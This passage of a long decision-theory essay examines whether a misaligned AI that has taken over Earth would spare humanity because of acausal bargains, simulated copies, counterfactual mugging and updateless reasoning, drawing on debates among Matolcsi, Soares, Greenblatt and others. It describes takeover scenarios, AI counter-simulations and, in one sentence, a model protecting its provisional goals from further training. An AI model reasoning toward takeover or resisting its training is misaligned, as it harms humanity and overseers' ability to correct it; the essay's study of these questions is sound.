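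Under Matolcsi's terms, the AI would already have rewritten itself to keep the bargain by the time it learned that it was probably real. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would have no reason to bind itself to a bargain with people in other worlds, but here its simulators may be waiting to reward it for the rewriting. It can't add a clause that frees it if no simulators appear, because that clause would fail their inspection. If it finishes and none appear, it learns that it is probably real and will never be rewarded, but by then it no longer wants to break its word.

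The AI may also find evidence that simulators would be unwilling to fake. Matolcsi thinks the simulated AIs must be allowed to be sentient, because otherwise any sentient AI would know it was real. But he would never create an AI whose life was constant misery. If humans accidentally built one, it could infer that it wasn't in a simulation run by people like him, and that it could kill everyone without losing a reward. He considers this unlikely and accepts the risk.

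### Omega's simulation of you

The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you. Suppose that on heads, Omega runs a simulation in which you hear that the coin landed tails, and pays the real you $10,000 if the simulated you hands over $100. On tails, it asks the real you for the $100. Either way, exactly one version of you hears that the coin landed tails, so if you hear this, there is a one-half chance that you are the simulation. Knowing that Omega is honest doesn't help you tell which version you are, because the simulated Omega truthfully reports a simulated coin. Paying therefore has the same expected value as the policy of paying had before the toss. A CDT agent can accept this, since the simulated you handing over $100 causes Omega to pay the real you.

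Whoever is deciding has to care about the real person's money, because the simulated person gets nothing. An AI that wants paperclips wherever they are meets this condition, and those offering the reward in Matolcsi's proposal can also reward the simulated AI itself.

Omega might instead work out your choice without running anything that could wonder whether it was real, for example by proving a theorem about your decision procedure. A CDT agent that knew this would have no reason to pay. Ryan Greenblatt raised the same point about Matolcsi's scheme, saying that using simulations rather than predictions matters only if the AI follows CDT or is confused about decision theory. Matolcsi was willing to use predictions for updateless AIs, but he wasn't sure that the first AI to take over would be updateless, or that anyone could predict a complex agent accurately without creating something that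 has its experiences.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

Soares thought the number of simulations did no work in the argument, since an AI that cares about the world outside doesn't care how many of its copies are in simulations. Substituting the formula for m into the CDT agent's inequality largely bears him out. It becomes

p·n·b > (1 − p)·c,

which is the original inequality for a perfectly reliable payer, with the total payment n·b in place of b. A million simulations that pay ten planets each give such an AI the same incentive as one that pays ten million.

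Matolcsi agreed that an AI that maximizes expected paperclips would see no difference. He would still run the million simulations, because the payments would take the same resources and an AI less used to this kind of reasoning might take the offer more seriously if it thought it was probably in a simulation. Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought the simulations were mostly a distraction from the trade between worlds, and that trying to fool a young superintelligence would invite retaliation from older ones.

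Soares had a different objection for the case of an AI that cares about its own experiences in proportion to how many copies have them. He called the scheme a threat in the technical sense, because humans would have no reason to make the offer if the AI were sure to ignore it, and the AI would be better off if they never made it. He argued that a sensible AI ignores such threats. Matolcsi replied that he wants every simulated AI to be glad that someone created it, so even one that refuses the offer gets a server or some chance of survival.

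Which of them is right depends on what the AI is maximizing. If it wants as many surviving copies as possible, every simulation in which it has some chance of surviving is a gain. If it wants the largest possible share of its copies to succeed, simulations that humans may switch off make things worse, and Soares's description fits. Soares added that if the scheme needs an AI that is foolish in one particular way, someone has to reliably make the AI foolish in that way, which is hardly easier than aligning it.

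One reader of Nelson's proposal suggested that a rogue AI would make itself unable to understand such offers before it looked at the outside world. Simulators would then see that their offer was useless. But this doesn't help the AI if they still run the simulations. With Nelson's payoffs, an AI that can't understand the offer gets 1 in the real world and 0 in a simulation, while one that complies gets 0.999. Not understanding the offer is therefore better only if the chance of being in a simulation is below one in a thousand, and in that case an AI that understood the offer would refuse it anyway.

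### Counter-simulations

In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Lucius Bushnaq objected that a misaligned AI that wins could run its own simulations of young AIs taking over, to reassure its earlier self. If humans win with a small probability p and run s simulations whenever they do, the AI needs to run about s·p/p′ simulations to reduce the chance of being in a human simulation to p′. These could be short and crude, and since the AI wins far more often than humans do, it can easily run more of them than humans do.

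At the usual odds of 20% for a human win and 80% for an AI win, suppose the humans run 1,000 simulations if they win and the AI runs 2,500 if it does. Weighted by probability, the human simulations count for 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and the AI's for 0.8 × 2,500 = 2,000. A young AI would then put the chance that it is in a human simulation at about 9%, compared with more than 99% if the AI ran no simulations.

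For a CDT agent, though, these extra simulations also lower the chance that it is real, from about 0.4% to 0.04%. The agent loses a planet by sparing Earth only if it is real. In a simulation run by its older self, it loses nothing either way. Sparing Earth therefore has an expected gain of about 0.9 planets from the human simulations and an expected loss of 0.0004 planets. Counter-simulations that reward nobody don't change the agent's choice, because they reduce the chance that it is real and the chance that it is in a human simulation by the same factor.

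To change the incentive to spare Earth, the AI would have to reward its simulated copies for *taking* Earth. Matolcsi made a similar point, that the AI would need more resources to outbid humanity than to run the simulations. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, but an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up that much to take it. A paperclip-maximizer has a further problem, because it was going to make the paperclips anyway. It could use them as a reward only by threatening to withhold some if its simulated copy spared Earth.

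Counter-simulations are more worrying if the AI wants to survive. Matolcsi conceded that such an AI might conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times over, and give every copy eternal life. He didn't know how to reason about this. Nelson had already warned in *Things that could go wrong* (2007) that an AI using something like EDT might create many simulated copies of itself. An EDT agent that takes over and plans to do this has evidence that it is already one of the copies and therefore safe.

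Bushnaq doubted that anyone would need an arms race. He expected a good decision theory to ignore the number of simulations and consider only the AI's chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humans would provide in return. For example, if Alice would win a fight with Bob over a pie with probability 1 − p, they might agree to give Bob roughly p of it. Simulations wouldn't enlarge humanity's share, which might sustain it for a billion years or only for one. Greenblatt guessed that a tiny share, a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources, would be enough to keep it from killing everyone, and that naturally evolved life controls perhaps half of all resources.

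Other simulators might want different things. In the comments on Nelson's list, Michael Vassar suggested that an AI might find a different kind of simulation more likely, or act on a tiny chance of an infinite payoff available only outside a simulation. Nelson mentioned an AI whose goals refer only to things outside any simulation. Such an AI would ignore rewards inside a simulation but still value ten real planets. Matolcsi allows that an AI could become so unsure of what its simulators want that it does as it likes. He thinks this is unlikely, because the descendants of humans have an obvious motive to simulate this particular moment on Earth.

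### Whether payers could simulate the right AIs

Soares's most technical objection was that those offering the bargain in other branches don't know which misaligned AIs actually arise. They would have to guess, and most of their guesses would describe AIs that never existed or that exist only in branches with almost no weight. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of a chamber and has since spread out. You can easily invent a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but if you ran the physics backwards from it, the gas would almost certainly not return to the corner.

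Suppose a payer's guesses are spread so widely that singling out a real AI takes N extra bits of information. Soares estimated that if an AI assigns probability p to being real, the probability that it is in a given simulation is roughly p × 2⁻ᴺ. With N = 20, that is about a millionth of p, so payers would need to run around a million simulations to make up for it. With N = 75, they would need 3.8 × 10²² simulations, each with its own ten-planet reward.

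Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant as the payers. If it knows only that humans win half the time and run two simulations whenever they do, it should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 2/3. It then learns the strength of gravity, that its creators have two eyes, and the name of the person who runs the company that built it. It can't calculate which of these facts physics would really produce, so each is equally surprising whether the AI is in a simulation or not, and the chance stays at 2/3.

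A commenter called dxu objected that the simulation hypothesis is always longer for an ideal reasoner that prefers shorter explanations, because it requires describing the physical universe and then also locating a simulation within it. Matolcsi replied that one has to locate Earth within the universe too, and that whoever runs the simulations could use real planets instead of computers if it made a difference.

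Soares and Matolcsi agreed to settle the matter with a $100 bet before a panel of judges, but Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms in private. He accepted that the payers' guesses needn't be more scattered than the outcomes physics produces. At the extreme, payers could wait until nearby aliens are about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. He also accepted that even if the guesses were widely scattered, AIs that couldn't tell the difference should take the deal, because AIs as a group would control more.

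Soares kept his broader conclusion, however. If buyers can use nearby aliens' AIs, they don't have to hide, and could approach an AI that had already won and buy the species that created it for a star. An AI that expected such buyers would save copies of its creators to sell, which is not the same as leaving them alive on Earth. Soares expected the buyers to act mostly on their own tastes instead of repaying a bargain, so he thought the result would be "weird rather than nice", though he withdrew his suggestion that hardly any of them would be keeping a deal. Matolcsi would still run invented simulations, so that an AI that saw no friendly aliens within reach could still suspect that it was in one.

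Later, dxu argued that Soares had conceded too much, because most of the worlds payers might imagine don't exist in any branch. An ideal reasoner would therefore correctly conclude that it was real if its observations fit a real branch and didn't fit any simulation that anyone actually runs. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence, and that payers who can't fool one have much less to bargain with. He thought it hardly mattered, because they could still buy from AIs nearby. dxu says it isn't clear how the argument applies to a reasoner with limited computing power, which is the only kind Matolcsi's payers have to convince. An AI that put off binding itself until it could do dxu's calculation would already have broken those payers' terms.

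## Which state of knowledge the AI would judge the bargain from

An updateless AI would still take Earth unless its prior gave humans a good enough chance of winning, and "its prior" could mean several things. Which meaning applies matters most for an AI that believes only one world exists, because if worlds where humans won are also real, even an AI that updates on its own victory may want what the humans there would give it for sparing Earth.

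Soares's 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives a small example of how much depends on the state of knowledge an agent judges from. An agent that follows FDT plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock can't react to anything, so the agent defects. Now suppose the agent thought it had a 10% chance of meeting the rock and a 90% chance of meeting someone who cooperates only with people who would cooperate with the rock. Say that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3. An agent that cooperates with both opponents gets 2, while one that would defect against the rock gets an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. So the FDT agent cooperates with the rock, and would defect only if it thought the rock was the more likely opponent.

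The humans in the victorious AI's own world can do nothing for it, so how it treats them depends on who else it thinks it might have faced.

In *EDT vs CDT* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how far back he should go when choosing the state of knowledge from which to judge his decisions. He had no doubts about going back to roughly what he knew in 2012, because he thought it obvious that anyone who can commit to something like updateless decision theory from now on should do so. He was unsure about going further. He could go back to 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or to some idealized version of his first coherent beliefs. He could also go back to a state in which he was mostly ignorant of his own values, or even of basic arithmetic.

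### Five places to stand

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Suppose there are 100 histories, all equally likely before anyone has built a powerful AI. In 15 of them, humans align their AI at the first attempt. In the other 85, they build a paperclip maximizer. In 2 of these they catch it during testing, in 2 more they shut it down later, after it has worked out the bargain, and in 1 they defeat its attack. In the remaining 80 it wins.

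The AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth, so the reward has to be more than (1 − p)/(p·r) planets, where p is again the prior chance of a human win and r is the reliability of those who would give the reward.

| Where the AI judges from | Human wins that count | p | Reward needed if r = 1 | Reward needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before it attacks | 1 | 1.2% | 80 planets | 800 planets |
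| When it first understood the bargain | 3 | 3.6% | 27 planets | 267 planets |
| The end of its training | 5 | 5.9% | 16 planets | 160 planets |
| Before it existed | 20 | 20% | 4 planets | 40 planets |
| Before it knew its own goals | 20, some of them as its own wins | 20% | Possibly none | Possibly none |

An AI that judges the bargain just before it attacks has the lowest p, partly because it chooses when to attack. A sensible AI waits until it expects to succeed, so the more patient it is, the worse the bargain looks.

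Christiano's confidence about 2012 applies most naturally to the second row, since an agent that understands why being updateless would be good, and can make itself updateless, should do so immediately. The timing depends on when the agent happens to come across the idea. An AI that learned of it from its training data would understand it by the end of training, so the second and third rows would be the same. An AI that first thought of it after winning would have p = 0 in the second row and would take Earth.

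The AI first has both settled beliefs and settled goals at the end of training, if training ends. It may never end if the company retrains the model every month, or if the model keeps learning while people use it. The AI's estimate at that point also need not be close to the 5.9% that an outside observer would give. It may have no idea how well its developers can tell whether it is misaligned.

Nobody holds the beliefs in the fourth row, so someone has to construct them, and the people who have thought most about this disagree. In the comments under Matolcsi's 2024 offer, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35% and took Soares's figure to be about 85%. If the payers always pay, half a planet is enough at Greenblatt's figure, but nearly six planets are needed at Soares's.

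Judging from an earlier point raises p, but it also includes humans who never built the AI and have to guess what it would have been like, whereas humans who stopped it have its code. Suppose r is 0.5 for humans who stopped the AI and 0.1 for those who never built it. The reward must then be above 80/(5 × 0.5) = 32 planets if the AI judges from the end of training, and above 80/(5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.1) = 20 planets if it judges from before it existed. The earlier standpoint is still better for humans, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of four.

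### Histories in which nobody built this AI

Fifteen of the twenty human wins come from histories where the paperclip-maximizer never ran. Armstrong argued in his *acausal trade* series that a deal covering such histories always comes too late, but he allowed an exception for simulations. If someone had simulated the possible agents in advance and let them negotiate, each simulated agent could have gained by agreeing, and a real agent that couldn't tell whether it was simulated might agree too.

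It is also unclear why humans who never met a paperclip-maximizer would make paperclips, since they may have avoided any one of many bad outcomes and don't know which.

Suppose the misaligned AI could have had any of 100 goals, all equally likely. To keep the sum simple, let all the human wins be ones where no misaligned AI ever ran. The winners set aside a total of B planets and give B/100 to each goal, as long as they predict that an AI with that goal would have spared Earth. Now take a paperclip-maximizer that judges from before anyone knew which goal would turn up. It has a chance of 0.8/100 of winning and giving up a planet, and a chance of 0.2 that paperclips get B/100 planets. Sparing Earth is better if

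0.2 × B/100 > 0.8/100,

so B has to be above 4, the same as when there was only one possible goal. The payers must spread their money over a hundred goals, but each of those goals was only a hundredth as likely to win.

An AI could instead forget whether humans built a misaligned AI, but remember that any such AI would have wanted paperclips. It then counts the full 0.8 as its own chance of winning, and the condition becomes 0.2 × B/100 > 0.8, or B > 400. With a billion possible goals, it becomes B > 4 billion. Both AIs judge the bargain from before they existed, and both put the chance of a human win at 20%. Their thresholds for B differ by a factor of a hundred, or a billion, because only the second AI remembers which goal a misaligned AI would have had.

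### Partners who turn out not to exist

James Faville, who joined the argument between Soares and Greenblatt under Matolcsi's post, defended trading with agents that never come to exist. He pointed out that people today can't make their decisions depend on what a distant AI does, so the trading partner on the human side is whatever follows them, probably an aligned AI, in worlds where humans succeed. If humans in fact had no chance, that aligned AI exists nowhere, and an agent that trades only with partners that exist would not trade with it.

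Faville thinks that insisting on this makes sense for people buying insurance, because they want to avoid a terrible outcome, and an offer with a high average payoff doesn't help them if it usually fails to pay. A paperclip-maximizer doesn't have this concern, because it always wants more paperclips and cares only about the average.

Suppose the AI can trade one planet for 1.5 planets from a partner that certainly exists, or for 10 from a partner that has a one-in-five chance of existing. The second offer is worth 2 planets on average, but the AI would have a four-in-five chance of getting nothing. An insurance buyer would take the first offer, and the paperclip-maximizer would take the second.

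Faville saw two advantages in dealing with such partners. Some of them, like many humans, want most to secure a modest share, so they will offer terms that look very generous to an agent that only cares how many planets it gets. Dealing with them also gives the agent more offers to choose from. But the agent will more often give something up for nothing, so the partner has to offer enough to make up for that, as Omega does by offering $10,000 against $100. Faville expected that many partners could do this.

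If he is right, the AI should base its calculation on something close to the ordinary estimate of humanity's chances (15% if one shares the pessimism Greenblatt attributed to Soares), not on the share of reality in which humans turn out to win, which Soares thought could be below one part in 2⁷⁵. If human winners reliably keep their side of the bargain, the AI would ask for about six planets using the first figure and more planets than exist using the second.

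Faville listed ways the trade could still fail. Finding a partner like humanity's aligned AI could take more resources than the trade brings in. The AI might have a better use for the same resources, one that doesn't leave it a profit to spend later. The aligned AI might also restrict what the other side may do with its planets, which would make them worth less. He guessed that if nothing requiring fewer resources saved humanity from a misaligned AI, some trade of this kind had a 30% chance of saving it to a substantial extent.

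This argument assumes an AI that is already updateless. Faville doesn't try to persuade an AI that updates. DiGiovanni cares about other worlds only while they might be real, so in the AI's place he could accept every step of the argument and still keep the planet.

### The patient with the tumor

The exchange that Faville was answering is about civilizations, not AIs. Greenblatt had in mind a kind of mutual insurance, in which civilizations that survive the arrival of advanced AI would spend a tiny part of their wealth paying the AIs that took over elsewhere to spare the people there. Soares objected that the civilizations most likely to survive can find this out by thinking a little longer. They will then refuse to join a pool full of doomed ones, just as people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge throat tumor.

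Greenblatt replied that you might well have wanted to join an insurance pool with the smoker when you were both ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people in which everyone has a one-in-ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old could promise to pay a millionth of that fortune in return for excellent health care if the fortune never comes. Many children would be wise to accept, and the insurers would make large profits. Real people do something similar when they buy life insurance young. Greenblatt attributed the lack of broader schemes to irrationality, legal obstacles, and the tendency of high-risk people to sign up first.

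He also put it in terms of planets. Suppose each planet now estimates its chance of being taken over at 50%, but could think for a while and learn that the chance is either 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Every planet would rather make the deal now than think first and then decide.

Soares thought that capable civilizations would rightly be suspicious of an offer that depended on their not thinking about how capable they were, and that they would find better insurance elsewhere. Greenblatt replied that nobody needs to be fooled. He argued that even if the problem turns out to be very hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that look about as competent as humanity now looks to Soares should keep control, which would be enough to rescue the rest.

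Soares then gave a version of the calculation that he could accept. If survivors spend a millionth of their resources, only one civilization in a thousand survives, and the AIs charge a thousand times over for distance and trouble, then a doomed civilization still gets a trillionth of its universe. He still had three doubts. The failures might be so correlated that almost the whole pool fails together. Other bidders might offer the AIs more. And aliens might buy the wrong thing for humans, such as a personal allowance of wishes that many people wouldn't survive.

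The bargain works like insurance, with the AI as the insurer. Humans pay a premium of ten planets in worlds where they win, and they keep Earth in worlds where they lose. An AI that has won knows it will not receive the premium, and an AI that updates on this would not agree to the bargain. Greenblatt replies that the AI should honor the bargain it would have made before it knew who would win.

The translation loses the real child who can sign, or at least be imagined signing, at age ten, because the AI did not exist when humanity was at the corresponding healthy stage. By the time the AI first ran, humans had already built a misaligned AI, and in the invented history that alone cut their chance from 20% to 5.9%. An AI that wants to judge from the equivalent of age ten therefore has to adopt someone else's point of view.

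### What to remember and what to forget

On the general form of this problem, Carlsmith leans toward decision theories on which you follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to from some standpoint that "forgets" things you now know. Following such a theory sometimes means taking a smaller payoff even when you know exactly what you would get from every option. MacAskill treats this as a violation of a basic principle of rationality. Carlsmith doesn't find the violation decisive, and is more troubled by how unclear it is which standpoint to use and which policy you would choose from it.

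If you rewind your own beliefs, you have to say how far. Carlsmith mentions going back to childhood, or to a soul waiting to be born that may or may not know logic. Childhood beliefs are a poor basis for this, since many people grew up in a religion they have since rejected, and few would want to be bound by the policies they'd have chosen then. You could instead imagine a superintelligent version of your childhood self, but it would have to be superintelligent about everything except the facts you want it not to know.

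Picking the right date isn't enough to settle which state of knowledge to use. In counterfactual mugging, you have to reason as if you know how Omega's game works but not how the coin landed, and it's possible that nobody has ever been in that position.

The AI could be in a better position than Carlsmith's reader here. If it read about the bargain during training, then it really did once know the terms without knowing who would win. But it would still have to decide which of its other knowledge to set aside, and there's no obvious line between evidence that predicts the outcome and knowledge of the outcome itself. Suppose it remembers that, for years, the humans ignored warnings, skipped tests and raced one another. If it sets aside only its victory, it might put the chance of a human win at 0.5% and want 199 planets. If it also sets aside the humans' mistakes, because they are part of how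 it won, it might go back to 20% and want four.

One participant in a forum discussion of UDT suggested a practical reason to judge from a state of knowledge only a little short of your current one. An agent that judges from almost total ignorance could in principle coordinate with itself across every possibility, but no one, including the agent, could compute what it would decide. The other players need to work out your policy before they respond to it. On this view, the best state of knowledge for the AI to judge from is one that the other parties to the bargain can reconstruct. That favors something public, such as what a well-informed observer would have believed on a particular date, over the AI's own internal state at the time, but it leaves open which date to use.

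### When the AI thinks of something new

An AI may have become updateless before it had ever thought of the bargain. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its prior didn't include. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan, while an open-minded agent forms a new prior that includes it.

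The new prior covers everything the agent can now conceive of. Its probabilities are the ones the agent now thinks it should have assigned at "time 0", the point of view from which it decided to become updateless. The agent then follows the policy that is best by this prior, among those consistent with its past actions. This differs from updating on evidence because the agent doesn't rule out any possibility based on what has happened since time 0.

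In one example, Alice and another driver are heading for each other in a game of Chicken, and the other driver predicts her policy perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she keeps going and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he keeps going, and −10 if they crash. She therefore plans to keep going whatever he does, and expects him to foresee this and swerve. He keeps going, and it occurs to Alice only now that he might be crazy, a driver who never swerves for anyone.

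If she is closed-minded, she drives on and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability, q, she should have given at the outset to his being crazy. The policy of always driving on is worth −10q, and the policy of swerving if he doesn't is worth −1, so she swerves if q is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of driver equal chances, q is 1/2 and she swerves.

Suppose an AI became updateless at the end of its training in order to deal with rival AIs, and only after winning considered that humans in another world might reward it for sparing Earth. If it is closed-minded, it takes Earth. If it is open-minded, it asks what chance it should have given, at the end of training, to humans winning and rewarding it. With the invented numbers, that chance, p, is 5.9%, and the AI spares Earth if humans who reliably reward such AIs would offer more than 16 planets.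 Armstrong's agent, which first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed, keeps its money. The open-minded AI also considers the bargain only after the outcome is settled, but it may still spare Earth if it hasn't already destroyed it.

Macé and colleagues leave open how the AI should set the new probabilities. A popular rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities the same. Suppose the AI had considered only two outcomes, "I win" and "humans win and keep everything", at odds of 4 to 1. It then thinks of a third, "humans win and would pay ten planets", and gives it probability x. Keeping the old ratio leaves a probability of 0.8 × (1 − x) for its own victory, and sparing Earth is better if 10x is more than that, which means x above about 7.4%. The rule doesn't determine x, so it doesn't settle whether the AI spares Earth.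 Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility can itself be a reason to change your mind about the old ones.

An open-minded agent can also be exploited. The normal driver can foresee that Alice will swerve once she thinks of a crazy driver, so he keeps going, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Humans are well placed to do something similar to an AI by writing about generous payers in other worlds. This takes little effort, and the writing can reach the AI whether or not any payer would keep the promise. An AI might refuse to revise its plan in response if it never let new ideas leave it worse off against the people who planted them.

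Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness, one that guards against exploitation and one that always follows the best policy according to the revised prior. They show that no agent can always have both properties, and they prefer the second. In the Chicken game, an Alice who guards against exploitation keeps going and crashes whenever the other driver really is crazy, which happens too often by her own revised estimate.

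A reader of the LessWrong copy, *Open minded updatelessness*, objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up no *expected* value, because it is doing what would have been best by the probabilities it now thinks it should have started with. When it made its commitments, it knew there were things it hadn't thought of, and it deferred to a later self that would know more.

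The AI's later self may have changed its prior as well as its list of possibilities. One of the idea's originators explained in the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT* that an agent can revise its prior through "philosophy", by reflecting on how one ought to set priors. If there were a single correct prior, the agent could adopt it, and this would settle what odds the AI should have given humans. Nobody has produced such a prior, and without one the AI's conclusion depends on principles it may arrive at only long after it has won.

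Payers have to predict what the AI will do with Earth, and Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate. An AI that might always think of another consideration is harder to predict. If payers therefore pay less often, r falls, and the AI might have done better to adopt a closed-minded policy at the right moment, if it could tell when that was.

### Not knowing one's own goals

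The last row of the table goes furthest. In a comment on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, one reader said any hope they had in decision theory came mostly from the possibility that a fully worked-out UDT would tell an agent to go back to a point where it didn't know which agent it was, though they added that this could be crazy.

Suppose the AI judges the bargain without knowing whether it wants paperclips or what humans want, and gives these goals weights of 0.8 and 0.2, matching their chances of winning. Let a planet's worth of paperclips have value 1 under the paperclip goal and a living Earth have value v under the human goals, measured on the same scale. Sparing Earth after a paperclip victory would lose 0.8 × 1 under the first goal and gain 0.2 × v under the second, so the AI would adopt that policy if v is above 4.

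That is the same figure as the four planets in the fourth row, but here nobody is handing over any planets. The AI's choice doesn't depend on whether a civilization in which humans won would predict it correctly or make any paperclips. It spares Earth because a living Earth would be good according to a goal that might have been its own. This reasoning no longer involves a bargain and is closer to the moral idea of choosing rules for a society without knowing what place you will have in it.

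An AI judging from behind the veil could give humans more than the bargain would, or less. If humans value a second living planet nearly as much as the first, the AI would give them that too, and so on until the next planet was worth less than 4 to them. But the answer depends on v, and there's no agreed way to compare how much a human cares about Earth with how much a paperclip-maximizer cares about a planet of paperclips. A forum writer who wanted UDT to go back to earlier values as well as earlier beliefs ran into this problem, and remarked that the change would make UDT more like an ethical theory.

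The agent could also consider more than two possible goals. The same writer imagined a paperclip-maximizer in a world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. A lollipop-maximizer turns up and says it would have handed over everything it had if their positions were reversed, so the paperclip-maximizer should now do the same. The writer was willing to accept that deal, but not a similar demand from something that wanted as much pain as possible in a world where pain was easy to cause. Anyone who includes human goals behind the veil has to explain why these other goals are excluded. If human goals are one of a thousand equally weighted possibilities, Earth survives only if a living Earth scores higher, on whatever scale the agent uses, than anything the other goals would have it do with the planet.

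A critic replied to the first commenter that by the time an AI can rewrite itself to be this ignorant, it already knows what it wants, and sharing with every goal it might have had is mostly a loss by its actual goals. The critic saw no incentive for the AI to make the change, and pointed out that ordinary cooperation with similar reasoners, or trade through simulations, requires much less. The commenter agreed that the thick veil was unlikely, but said it was the most plausible route they could see from UDT to a good outcome for humans.

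Another participant pointed out that functional decision theory (FDT) doesn't by itself require an agent to stop treating its own values as special. An FDT agent decides for every copy and every prediction of itself at once, so it doesn't treat its own body as the only place where its decision happens. But it still treats its own values as the ones that count.

Armstrong objects to the extreme form of the idea, a universal agreement under which every agent serves an average of all possible values, ignoring the fact that it exists. Such an agreement gives no benefit to an agent that already exists. It also requires everyone to share a prior, and it needs a rule for how hard to try to exclude logically impossible agents. He says humans aren't idealized FDT agents and have no duty to join, so the agents they build have no duty to join either.

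An AI might at some point know about the bargain but not its own goals. Partway through training, a model could have read the threads about the bargain while its goals were still forming. But a model with no goals would have no motive to bind itself to anything, and one with provisional goals would be motivated to protect them from further training.

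## Whether the AI may set aside facts it can calculate

An AI could judge the bargain using only the evidence available well before its takeover and still refuse to keep it. A superintelligence can think about that evidence for much longer than anyone did at the time. It might work out how hard it is to give a trained system the goals its makers want, and conclude that humans, given their habits, were never going to manage it. It would reach this conclusion without learning of any new event. A truth that can be reached by thought alone, such as a digit of pi, is a logical fact, and to keep the bargain this AI would have to choose as if it didn't know one.

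### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov wrote a follow-up to counterfactual mugging in which Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. The digit is 8, and because it is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Before Omega told you the digit, you had no idea what it was, so a policy of paying looked worth $4,950 on average, the same as with the coin.

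If a coin landed tails, you can still fully describe a world where it landed heads without contradicting yourself, but you can't do that for a world where the 10,000th digit is odd. If you assume the digit is odd, you can prove anything, including both that Omega pays you and that it doesn't, so that world has no definite value in the sum that an updateless agent maximizes. It also has no weight in that sum, because ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1 and its denial a probability of 0.

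Some people think the two kinds of ignorance deserve the same treatment anyway. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) imagined a safe that contains an ordinary fact about the world and opens only if you solve a mathematical problem. Until you solve it, not knowing the fact feels exactly like not knowing the solution. This is a good reason to want one theory that covers both, but the example doesn't provide one.

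Omega also has a problem, because it has to find out what you would have done if an odd digit had been even, or an even one odd. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so you get the $10,000 if you would have paid on an even digit. Suppose you are a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega runs you, you will calculate a 5 and pay. Nesov's Omega instead replaces the calculation with "even" and sees you keep your money, so you get no reward. One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if an odd number were even, because the answer depends on which part of the program Omega replaces. Omega could ask only what you would do on being *told* that the digit was even, which does have an answer, but an agent that checked the digit would find out that this was false.

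Another suggestion was that Omega should compare proofs of what you would do and believe the shorter one. There may be a short proof that you would pay on an even digit, and only a much longer one that you wouldn't, because the longer proof has to include calculating the digit and then use the contradiction with the assumption that it is even. Someone replied by asking why an agent should lose its reward merely because a digit happened to be easy to calculate.

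### Paperclips or staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) comes closest to the victorious AI's situation. In its thought experiment, you wake up as a paperclip-maximizer in control of a universe, and Omega tells you that you have control because of the value of the millionth digit of pi.

| Millionth digit | Who controls the universe | Paperclips it could hold | Staples it could hold |
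|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (the truth) | You | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | A staple-maximizer | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

A staple-maximizer then asks you to hand the universe over. Before you knew the digit, you would have wanted a deal in which the winner gave control to the loser, because it offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. But you have checked the digit, and nothing you do will get you the larger number. Dai asked how far this principle is supposed to go, and whether you would also have to honor the deals you would have made before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

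Nesov first thought you should keep the universe. Both maximizers can calculate the digit, so they can use it when they work out a joint plan and ignore the world where the digit is even, whereas the heads world would count if a coin were used. Dai then supposed that Omega had explained the setup earlier, when you couldn't yet calculate the digit, and offered to replace you with an AI that would hand over control. Accepting seems right, so a theory that recommends keeping the universe would also recommend abandoning the theory beforehand. Nesov changed his mind more than once and ended up saying he was confused, and Dai was in a similar state.

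*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a forum post based largely on ideas from its writer and Paul Christiano, describes the same conflict between a "stupid" agent and a "smart" one. The stupid agent can't calculate the digit, so it should agree to pay. The digit is as obvious to the smart agent as 1 = 1, so it should refuse. But if the stupid agent had to write a smart agent, it would write one that paid.

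The post suggests that the smart agent should inherit a "logical prior" from makers who couldn't do the calculation. This prior assigns weights to sets of axioms, some of which contradict themselves in ways the makers hadn't noticed. One set might be arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". To estimate what would follow from running a program, the agent randomly samples valid proofs from these sets, favoring short ones, and looks at their conclusions. A set that contradicts itself can prove anything, but absurd conclusions tend to need long proofs, so they should get little weight. The agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an answer directly. It can therefore pay Omega when the digit goes against it, and still calculate the digit first when offered an ordinary bet on it.

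A logical prior of this kind would suit humans well. People building AI don't know how hard alignment is, and an AI that kept their uncertainty would assign a substantial probability to a human win, whatever it later calculated. But its makers would have to build that prior into it, and this AI is dangerous because they failed to build in what they wanted.

### Looking before the deal

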